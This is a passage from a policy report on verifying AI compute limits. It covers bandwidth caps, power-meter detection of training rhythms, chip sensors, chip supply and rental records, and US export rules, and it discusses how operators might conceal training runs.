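| Training two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters | 2–3 GB per second |
| Answering text requests with Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 KB per second |
| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps |

These figures exclude the initial loading of the model, which exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or having a trusted server check each model before it enters the cluster.

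The team measured traffic but did not test how much a cap would slow training. They judged that a hard limit of 1 MB per second would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, and mentioned a 100-fold slowdown only as an example. Their traffic figures suggest a much larger effect for ordinary training, since moving 2 GB at 1 MB per second takes more than half an hour instead of one second. The one deliberate workaround they tried set off the alarm, but this was a basic test, and better methods might stay below the limit.

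The image results are less reassuring at a larger scale. A group of 128 chips is 32 times the size of the whole test system. If traffic grew in proportion, the group would send about 22 MB per second, more than the 13 MB per second that Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-communication training. Compressing the images would help, but a single cap may not work for every kind of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting the limit to the service.

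They conclude that bandwidth limits are promising and simple to set up, but have "multiple major downsides". In this version, the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. The tests also used only four chips and small models, so they are weak evidence about a commercial cluster, where one copy of a model may span dozens of chips. The team did not test reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference and so might continue under a cap.

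### Recording compared with capping

Capping is cheaper to install than recording. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a software version would take engineers a few weeks and need no new hardware. A version that rival governments could trust would also need secure network equipment and regular inspections, which they did not price. The main drawback for the operator would be that capped chips could not switch to large-scale training when demand for inference fell. Recording costs more in equipment but lets the operator use the chips for anything it declares.

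Recording could also prove more than a cap. If a verifier can match the samples to declared work, they show which model the chips were running and what they were doing with it. A cap shows only that large-scale training across several groups would have been impractically slow. It doesn't show whether the model was approved or forbidden, or rule out training within a group. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without sending any gradients to other groups. A 576-chip rack would reach it much sooner, so the growth of copper networks weakens caps as well as taps.

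The choice between capping a site and recording its traffic may depend on what the site is for. A site that only serves users would lose little under a cap, and its operator would not have to let anyone sample its traffic. A company that trains approved models can't cap the chips it uses to train them, so a verifier would need recordings of the traffic at that site.

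## Can a power meter tell training from inference?

A power meter on a data centre's supply cable records only how much electricity the site uses, but it could help monitor copper racks and TPU pods, which are hard to tap. Chips that train a model together go through the same phases at the same time, whatever cables connect them, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern.

### Why training has a rhythm

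According to Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, chips use much more power while computing than while exchanging results, so a synchronised training job's power use rises and falls with every batch. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this as roughly one cycle a second, with a drop of about 30% during each exchange. In the first section's example of a 10 MW run, power would swing by up to 3 MW. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the swing is present at the grid connection as well as in the racks because the chips stay in lockstep.

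During inference, separate copies of the model answer different requests, and the software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step. Power use still fluctuates, but not at regular intervals, and the fluctuations of separate copies partly cancel out. The total power use of a hundred independent copies fluctuates only about ten times as much as that of one copy (the square root of 100), while that of a hundred synchronised chips fluctuates a hundred times as much as that of one chip.

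### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm isn't perfectly steady, because every chip in a run has to wait for the slowest, so one fault changes the pace of the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that overheating chips and congested links can slow a run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Each slowdown moves the rhythm to another frequency. Over a whole recording, the rhythm's energy spreads across many frequencies, so a verifier who breaks the meter readings down into frequencies won't find one that stands out.

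Their method follows the rhythm as it moves. They tested it on simulated data, because operators do not publish measurements from large training sites:

1. A simulated data centre runs one large job, which takes 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. The large job is either inference or training, with a rhythm of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second (Hz).
2. A simulated meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes, with a small random error.
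3. The software cuts this recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each, from about 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.
4. A tracker picks one frequency per frame, looking for a path that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around.
5. The software reports training if the path's score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of the inference recordings reach.

The score is *V* = (*S* − *J*) / 36. *S* is the sum, over all frames, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen frequency's strength to the frame's median. *J* is the number of steps the path takes between neighbouring frequencies. The gain in *S* from a one-step move therefore offsets the increase in *J* immediately if the new frequency is at least 2.7 times as strong as the old one. Random noise can produce a strong frequency in one frame, but it rarely produces strong frequencies close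 together over a series of frames.

There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best path to each frequency in each frame, since any way of continuing a worse path to the same point would also continue the best one. This takes about 18,500 comparisons. Researchers use the same technique to follow faint tones in sonar recordings and to search for gravitational waves.

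Kimpson and colleagues compared the tracker with a search for one fixed frequency:

| Typical drift | Training detected by fixed-frequency search | Training detected by tracker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 Hz | 59% | 100% |
| 0.4 Hz | 23% | 100% |

Even with a drift of 1.5 Hz, far more than the faults above would normally cause, the tracker detected 96% of the training runs from a single five-minute window.

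A simple meter is enough, but an ordinary billing meter, which records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, is far too slow. The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each covering no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. It also collapsed when each reading averaged power over a full second, because the rise and fall cancel out. A meter that filters out fluctuations too fast for it to measure properly would need about 3.4 readings a second.

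### False alarms over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year, at a site that did nothing but inference. Only about 6% of days would have no false alarms.

A verifier needs a rule that covers many windows, such as investigating only if the tracker flags at least ten in a day. If false alarms occur independently, an inference site would reach ten flags on fewer than one day in 1,000. Undisguised training would reach ten within the first hour, because the tracker detects it in nearly every window.

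Kimpson and colleagues use a rule that can raise an alarm before the end of the day. For each window, they calculate *p*, the share of 5,000 known inference windows that score at least as high. They multiply together 1/(2√*p*) for all the windows so far and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical inference window has a *p* of about 0.5, which multiplies the product by 0.7. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a *p* of 0.0002 and multiplies it by 35, so two of these at the start are enough for an alarm.

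An inference site has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off this alarm, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, there were three false alarms, close to the maximum of two expected on average.

Both rules assume that a false alarm in one window doesn't make another more likely. At a real site, a harmless machine with a regular cycle might run all afternoon and set off the tracker in every window. Counting windows reduces false alarms that happen at random, but not those caused by a load that always looks like training.

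### When the operator tries to hide training

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of concealment at various strengths. In 43 of the 46 combinations, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the windows. The most effective concealment hid 73% of the windows, but over a full day, the rule for combining windows detected 87% of the runs concealed this way.

Watching for longer would hardly help detect the other 13% of runs, because in nearly all of them the windows looked so much like inference that the evidence did not build up over time. An operator who knew in advance which runs would escape detection could therefore avoid it more often than the 87% suggests.

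Concealment also makes training less efficient. In tests with a small model of 30 million parameters, the two most effective forms needed 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same quality. The tracker took no more than six hours to catch every run that used the second form, so the 93% figure matters more. Better training settings reduced that figure to 81%. At 93%, the example run on 10,000 H100s would take 56 days instead of 29, or need 19,300 chips to finish in 29. That might deter a company racing its rivals, but it might not deter a government determined to break a treaty. Nobody has measured how much extra computing concealment would require for a frontier model.

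### A real data centre, measured from the grid

The simulations rest on published descriptions of training, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference power and could not check it against a working site. Dominion Energy, an electricity company in Virginia, provides some evidence that power use at large computing sites does have rhythms. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced power swings of 10–15 MW to the normal operation of a 100 MW data centre. Engineers had noticed the swings, which looked like a grid fault, after a line failure in July 2025.

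Over about a year of recordings, the rhythm changed several times. It was most often 0.2 Hz, but it was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz around the time of the line failure. Each pattern lasted at least several days. In December 2024 the frequency drifted continuously, much as assumed in the simulations, but it was steadier in 2025. Mishra and colleagues do not report what the servers were doing, so we can't tell from their data whether a "training" label from the tracker would have been correct.

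The site's most common rhythm is slower than any the tracker searches for. The largest training runs may also be too slow for it. Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1-405B imply one batch every 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 Hz, and Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run would finish one about every five seconds. A verifier could use longer frames to search for slower rhythms, but the published detection rates don't cover them.

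Grid companies already own suitable instruments. Chatterjee (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, explains that common grid monitors report 30 to 120 times a second and work well for rhythms below 5 Hz but are unreliable for faster ones. In one event in Texas, such a monitor showed a 15–20 MW swing at 7.5 Hz, while a more detailed recorder showed a 50 MW swing at 23 Hz.

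Data centres may soon have more of these instruments. In May, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued the alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). In it, NERC recommends continuous recording at large computing sites and asks grid planners to find out whether each site does training, inference or something else. The recommendations are not binding, and NERC's proposed register of computing sites would only include those of at least 20 MW, twice the power of the example run.

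### Other loads with a similar rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in power use, which training is not always the cause of. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate detectors on several loads other than training, including requests arriving at regular intervals, a non-AI program with a repeating cycle and the chips' own power controls. Every detector misclassified each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. Large batches of inference, such as a company testing a model on thousands of questions overnight, might also be misclassified.

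A verifier could keep a list of harmless rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the site, and an operator who knew what was on it could exploit it. The treaty might also permit some training. The tracker would detect a small, lawful run too, but could not measure how much computing the run used.

### Batteries, smoothing and looser synchronisation

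Grid companies want to remove the power swings that a verifier would look for, because these swings can damage generators and disturb other customers' supply. Several North American grid operators have proposed limits on them, according to Chatterjee. NVIDIA has built power smoothing into its GB200 systems, which can limit how fast power use changes and keep it above a set minimum. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes energy storage inside racks as technically mature. Larger batteries for a whole site are promising, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling them as an open problem.

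Enough storage between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm completely, so at a site with smoothing equipment, a flat reading from the grid side does not show whether training is taking place. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this much storage. They suggest placing another meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, inspectors would need a meter in every rack or a way to sample the racks.

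Looser synchronisation would also weaken the signal. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, groups of chips train without waiting for one another. The chips within each group still work in step, so each group probably has its own power rhythm, but these rhythms would partly cancel out at a shared meter. Nobody has tested the tracker on reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

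### Sensors closer to the chips

Two other studies from 2026 took sensor readings from single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings from labelled examples, could then distinguish training, inference and non-AI work when tested on models that were not in those examples. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. The dip occurs even when a chip works alone, so it doesn't depend on synchronisation between chips.

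The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one in 256. The number of probes needed is a bigger obstacle, because a large site has hundreds of thousands of chips. Inspectors could probe a random sample of chips, as with the taps on internal links, but they would have to keep moving the probes because the operator would know where they were.

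Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, so they needed no extra sensors. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier also worked well on types of chip it had not been trained on.

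| | Site meter | Probe on one chip | Chip's own readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Data | Simulated | One H200 | Nine types of chip |
| Undisguised training | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 97% overall accuracy | 98.2% overall accuracy, 3.06% false alarms |
| Hardest disguise | 27% of windows detected, but 87% of runs over a day | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test | 43–87% detected |
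| What the verifier must trust | The meter | The probe | The chip and its software |

False alarms are a bigger problem for single chips. With a decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 3.06% would mean 88 false alarms per chip per day.

Rahman and Tajdari's method also requires a way to stop the operator from changing the readings before they reach the verifier, and the hardware for this doesn't exist yet. The method is more practical for a cloud company checking what its customers run, because customers usually don't control the system that takes the readings.

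### Checking against declared work

A verifier could also look for anything that differs from what the operator declared, instead of trying to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a current probe on an H200. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work: reading prompts, generating answers and idling. It analysed overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows did not resemble this work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

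However, the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours. It ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy chip. The test also used only one chip and a small model, whereas a commercial operator would have to declare and record many different workloads.

The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on almost continuously while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. Other errors raised no alarms and made the detector miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run some training themselves to check that the detector still works. Even then, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless software change.

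### Why energy use doesn't reveal the amount of computing

Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. A meter outside the chip can't measure any of these, so a site's electricity use alone isn't a reliable way to tell whether it has exceeded a legal limit in FLOP.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100s, the worst case is 116% of the machine's rated capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster in some number formats than in others. In practice, the researchers hid at least 41%.

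If the verifier can also re-run the declared work and observe the conditions in which the chips operate, the limit falls to 5.9%. At a site with 200,000 H100s, that would equal 11,800 chips running at full speed, which could reach the EU's threshold in about ten days.

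## Which records show who is buying and renting AI chips?

Taps and meters work only at sites that a verifier already knows about, and they can't measure precisely how much computing a site has done. Records of chip sales and rentals may help a verifier find other sites. They can also help show how many chips a site has, which limits how much computing it can do.

An AI chip usually leaves a record at each step between the factory and the user:

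| Step | Who holds the record | What it shows | What a monitoring body would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Chip factories, mainly TSMC | How many logic chips the factory made, and for which designer | Inspections to confirm the count |
| Packaging | Packaging plants, mainly TSMC's | How many finished AI chips exist | A serial number for each chip |
| Sale | Nvidia and other vendors | Buyer, model, quantity and date | The final owner, because some buyers only assemble servers |
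| Customs | Customs agencies | Importer, type of goods and value | The exact model and number of chips |
| Installation | Data centre operators | Which chips are in which racks | Visits to check that they are still there |
| Resale | The seller and the new owner | The terms of a private deal | A duty to report every transfer |
| Rental | Cloud providers | Customer, number of chips and hours of use | A way to recognise the same customer at different providers |

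Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Such a registry would have to combine many of these records, and every unreported sale would make it less accurate, but only two of the eight proposals include measures to detect illegal chip trade.

### Counting chips at the factory

A finished AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the data. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that joins them to the memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, no other company can offer this packaging at a comparable scale or with so few rejects. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors at these four companies' plants could therefore count most new AI chips before anyone sells them.

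Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while logic chip supply did not. Someone who obtained unrecorded logic chips would still need scarce memory and a plant to package them.

Different companies make the parts of an AI chip, so a verifier could also check their records against each other, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so a million of them need 80 million GB. If the records showed a million H100s but 88 million GB of memory shipped for them, the verifier would have to find out what happened to the other 8 million GB, which is enough for another 100,000 chips. Some of it might be in warehouses or in chips that failed their tests.

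Delivery records from ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, show which factories could make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous models, a secret factory would be easier to build, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the data centres using its chips.

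They argue that governments could, as a last resort, halt production at the few plants involved. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. Closing the plants that supply nearly every AI company would be extremely costly, so the threat may not be credible for a minor violation.

US export law already requires chip factories to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, set out these duties in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are for data centres, and factories and packaging firms must overcome that presumption to avoid the strictest controls. In November 2026, BIS made the presumption harder to overcome for chips from designers in China and many other countries.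 The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises factories to check where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

### Epoch AI's census of chip owners

Outsiders can't see the factories' counts, so they have to infer the number of chips from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses chip vendors' reported revenue to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. For instance, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to divide this half among them, and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment.

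Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to show how much an outsider can trace. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch had linked 15.7 million, or 78%, to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. (The 15.7 million happens to equal Epoch's estimate of the whole world's stock at the end of 2025, so the two figures are easy to confuse.)

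The census counts chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch compares each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. A verifier would have to convert these figures back into physical chips before matching them to serial numbers or racks.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is high because a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, and 1% of them could reach the EU's threshold in the same time.

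Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using permits, company documents and satellite images, had found the facilities housing only 15% of the world's chips. Epoch's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* puts its coverage at 26% on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents. By 16 September, Epoch's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing at 86 sites. Epoch had expanded its research in the meantime, so the increase suggests that researchers could find much of what was missing in the spring with more work.

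The census also lags behind events. Vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later. Some data centres have several owners, and Epoch informally assigns their chips to one company. These limitations matter little for studying the industry, but a treaty inspector would need to know who could switch on a particular machine today.

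Epoch is even less certain about who uses the chips. It estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between its own AI research, its products and its cloud customers. That gap is 150 times the size of the example run in the first section.

### Customs records, resale and smuggling

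Chips become harder to track after they are sold. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers. Import totals could not show whether data centres there were renting the chips to Chinese companies, which appeared to be legal, or traders were smuggling them into China.

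Records of individual companies' purchases are more useful. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, has bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia since 2023, according to trade records cited in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. That would buy about 85,000 chips at $12 million per 256-chip unit, the price used earlier in discussing network taps.

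It was difficult to find out where the chips went next. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* recounts how slowly the case developed. The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales data by May 2025. In June, officials visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. Yet a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship them. The US government has now confirmed a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

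The same article reports that US authorities have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but the total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports that Epoch believes between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China through 2025. If each was about as fast as an H100, adding the higher figure would more than double the census's Chinese total, which excludes smuggled chips. The census starts from Nvidia's sales, so its world total probably already includes many of these chips, but under the wrong owner.

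A finished model might also show which chips its developer used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that a model's starting values depend on the type of chip that generated them, and that traces of them survive training. On this basis, DePue says four leading Chinese AI companies used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. Blaze Media's report cites no independent test of the method. Even if the method works, it can't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented them abroad.

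To track resale, a monitoring body would need each chip's serial number and a record of who received it at every transfer. Inspectors would then have to check some racks in person. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would help find chips that were moved without paperwork, provided the new owner could not interfere with the location check.

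Malaysia may soon provide some of the missing information about installation. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Regulators could check one figure against the other. If a site reported importing 10,000 H100s but drew only 3 megawatts instead of about 10, most of the chips might be idle, still in boxes or somewhere else, and an inspector could visit to find out.

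### Cloud providers as record keepers

Much of the computing for AI is rented, so the record of a chip sale names the cloud provider instead of the company training the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making cloud providers intermediaries between AI developers and governments, a role banks and airlines already have in other fields. Providers would keep records of large customers, verify some of their claims and, in some cases, refuse service to those who broke the rules.

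Companies that rent out AI chips already collect much of the data needed for monitoring, because they need it to run their business. A customer has to say how many chips they want and for how long, and give a name and a means of payment. The provider also monitors power, network traffic and data entering or leaving the cluster to keep the equipment working. Heim and colleagues argue that this data would probably reveal whether a large job is training or inference, and how much computing it used, without anyone reading the customer's code.

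The bill alone puts an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have used. The first section's example run used 10,000 H100s for 29 days, or about 7 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. If the provider's monitoring data shows that they averaged 40% of peak, the figure falls to 10²⁵. A verifier with both the bill and the monitoring data would have a much better estimate than one relying on a power meter outside the building.

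The records can't show what data a customer used to train a model or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues suggest that secure hardware might one day let customers prove this without revealing the rest of their work. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the technology into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the United States was preparing to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The plan rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers training frontier models. US checks on cloud customers have since developed mainly through export controls, which depend mostly on who uses the chips and much less on how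 large a model they train.

### What the law requires now

The most important new duty took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it gives certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around restrictions on physical chips by using the chips remotely.

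The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months.

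The rule combines the capacity of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources and work as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting enough of its chips to a Chinese company after delivery. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

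To enforce this, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how overseas data centres check their customers, including who owns or controls those customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Data centres also have to check their customers' clients, because the rule also covers an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company.

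Companies mostly keep these records themselves until BIS asks for them. A monitoring body would prefer regular reports, but the rule requires them in only one case. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is American or has an American parent. Exporters using this exemption must file a report every month. According to the National Law Review, each report lists the parties, their ultimate parents and any further users, as well as the destination, model, computing performance, quantity and date. This list does not include serial numbers, so officials could check totals but not track individual chips.

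The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and that exporters must file information with BIS to use it. But Epoch points out that many recommender systems now use large transformer models, the type used in chatbots. Power and network measurements taken while training one would probably be much like those for a language model, so the exemption depends heavily on what the customer declares.

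Other rules in force cover different parts of the chain:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they have to check or report |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on chip factories, tightened in November 2026 | Factories and packaging firms | The chip designer's location and ultimate parent |
| US rule on H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Exporters applying for a licence | The buyer's customer checks and its planned remote users in certain countries |
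| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Exporters and overseas data centres | Customers' ownership, and licences above the computing limit |
| EU AI Act | Model developers | Models that reach or will reach 10²⁵ training FLOP |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must show that the computing power they export will be no more than half of what they ship to customers for use in the United States. They must also name any planned remote users in China and several other countries. The US government therefore learns about some rentals inside China before the chips leave the factory.

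For other advanced chips, the buyer's ownership matters as much as the delivery address. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates. Company registers can therefore help show who is buying chips, but they can mislead if companies file inaccurate ownership information.

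The November rule may face legal challenges. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now argues that an existing rule has covered some of these rentals since 2023. If a court rejected this argument, the US could lose much of its access to overseas rental records. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

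### When one job is split across several accounts

The US limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so it does not appear to apply to the total one customer rents from several unrelated providers, each of which might see only a modest job. Seferis and Fist call deliberately exploiting this gap "compute structuring" and describe three forms. A developer can train a model in stages under different accounts, run parts of the job at the same time and combine the results, or disguise training as another kind of work.

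They conclude that a central body could probably detect all three if it received the right records. Providers would have to identify their customers, classify large jobs as training, inference or non-AI work, and report the size of each. The reports could use a customer code instead of a name, but every provider would have to use the same code for the same customer so that the central body could add the jobs together.

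Training in stages is simplest for a developer because the technical work hardly changes, but each stage has to start from the model the previous one produced. If one provider's records show a large transfer out at the end of a training job, and another's show a transfer in of similar size shortly before a new job, a verifier has reason to ask whether the two jobs are stages of the same run. There will often be an innocent explanation, since many companies download a published model and train it further on their own data, which would leave much the same records.

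Jobs that run at the same time have to exchange updates, so their network records may show transfers on matching schedules. Seferis and Fist considered simultaneous jobs less practical for frontier models because the experiments they knew of used only a few dozen chips and models with up to a billion parameters. The Covenant-72B run has since trained a model with 72 billion parameters. To detect a run like that, the central body would also need the storage company's records.

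How reliably providers can detect disguised work depends on how well they can classify jobs. A provider has more evidence than someone outside the building because it can compare a job's power use, memory use and network traffic. The earlier tests on single chips suggest that comparing them would catch most ordinary training, but the detection rate falls when customers try to hide it.

Seferis and Fist aim to slow secret training down, not to make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. They would count it as a success if detection forced the run to take three years or more, because the model would then be out of date. This delay may be enough for regulating companies that compete at the frontier, but it is less reassuring for a treaty with a fixed limit, since a model above the limit could be just as dangerous after three years.

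If a training run can last 18 months, the records would also have to cover small rentals. About 530 H100s running at 40% of peak could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Split equally among ten accounts, that is 53 chips each, or about five each for MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Providers could report such small rentals automatically, but the central body would receive a huge number of records from ordinary customers.

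Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. That may be true of a conventional run in a single data centre, but low-communication methods let smaller providers contribute. A reporting system would have to include them too, and it would still miss providers in countries that don't take part.

### Chips made in China, and companies that rent from nobody

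A Chinese factory can make a chip for a Chinese designer such as Huawei, which can sell it to a Chinese data centre, without creating a record abroad. Epoch estimates that China's stock of Huawei Ascend chips and of the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules came to 1.12 million H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days if all the chips worked on it at 40% of peak performance.

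Koopmanschap and Barten's system would require production to stop at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. China's factories are not secret, but its government might not let inspectors in. The supply of parts could also become less concentrated. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company CXMT wants 30% of the world DRAM market by 2030. DRAM is stacked to make high-bandwidth memory, so if CXMT became a major supplier to AI chip makers, counting chips only at TSMC and the three current memory companies would miss more of the total.

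Rental records don't cover companies that train on their own chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Much of this is for cloud customers, but Google and Meta also train their own models on their chips. A company's internal scheduling system may record these jobs in detail, but nobody outside the company needs a copy for billing or customer checks.

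Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by running jobs on its own chips. These records would be easier to collect than those of hundreds of small cloud providers, because there are so few large owners, but they would be harder to trust, because the company running the job would also be the one reporting it. A verifier would need taps or meters on the premises to check the reports. This problem will affect more of the largest training runs if OpenAI and Anthropic buy their own chips, which Epoch says both are reportedly interested in doing.

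## How large a data centre could stay outside the network?

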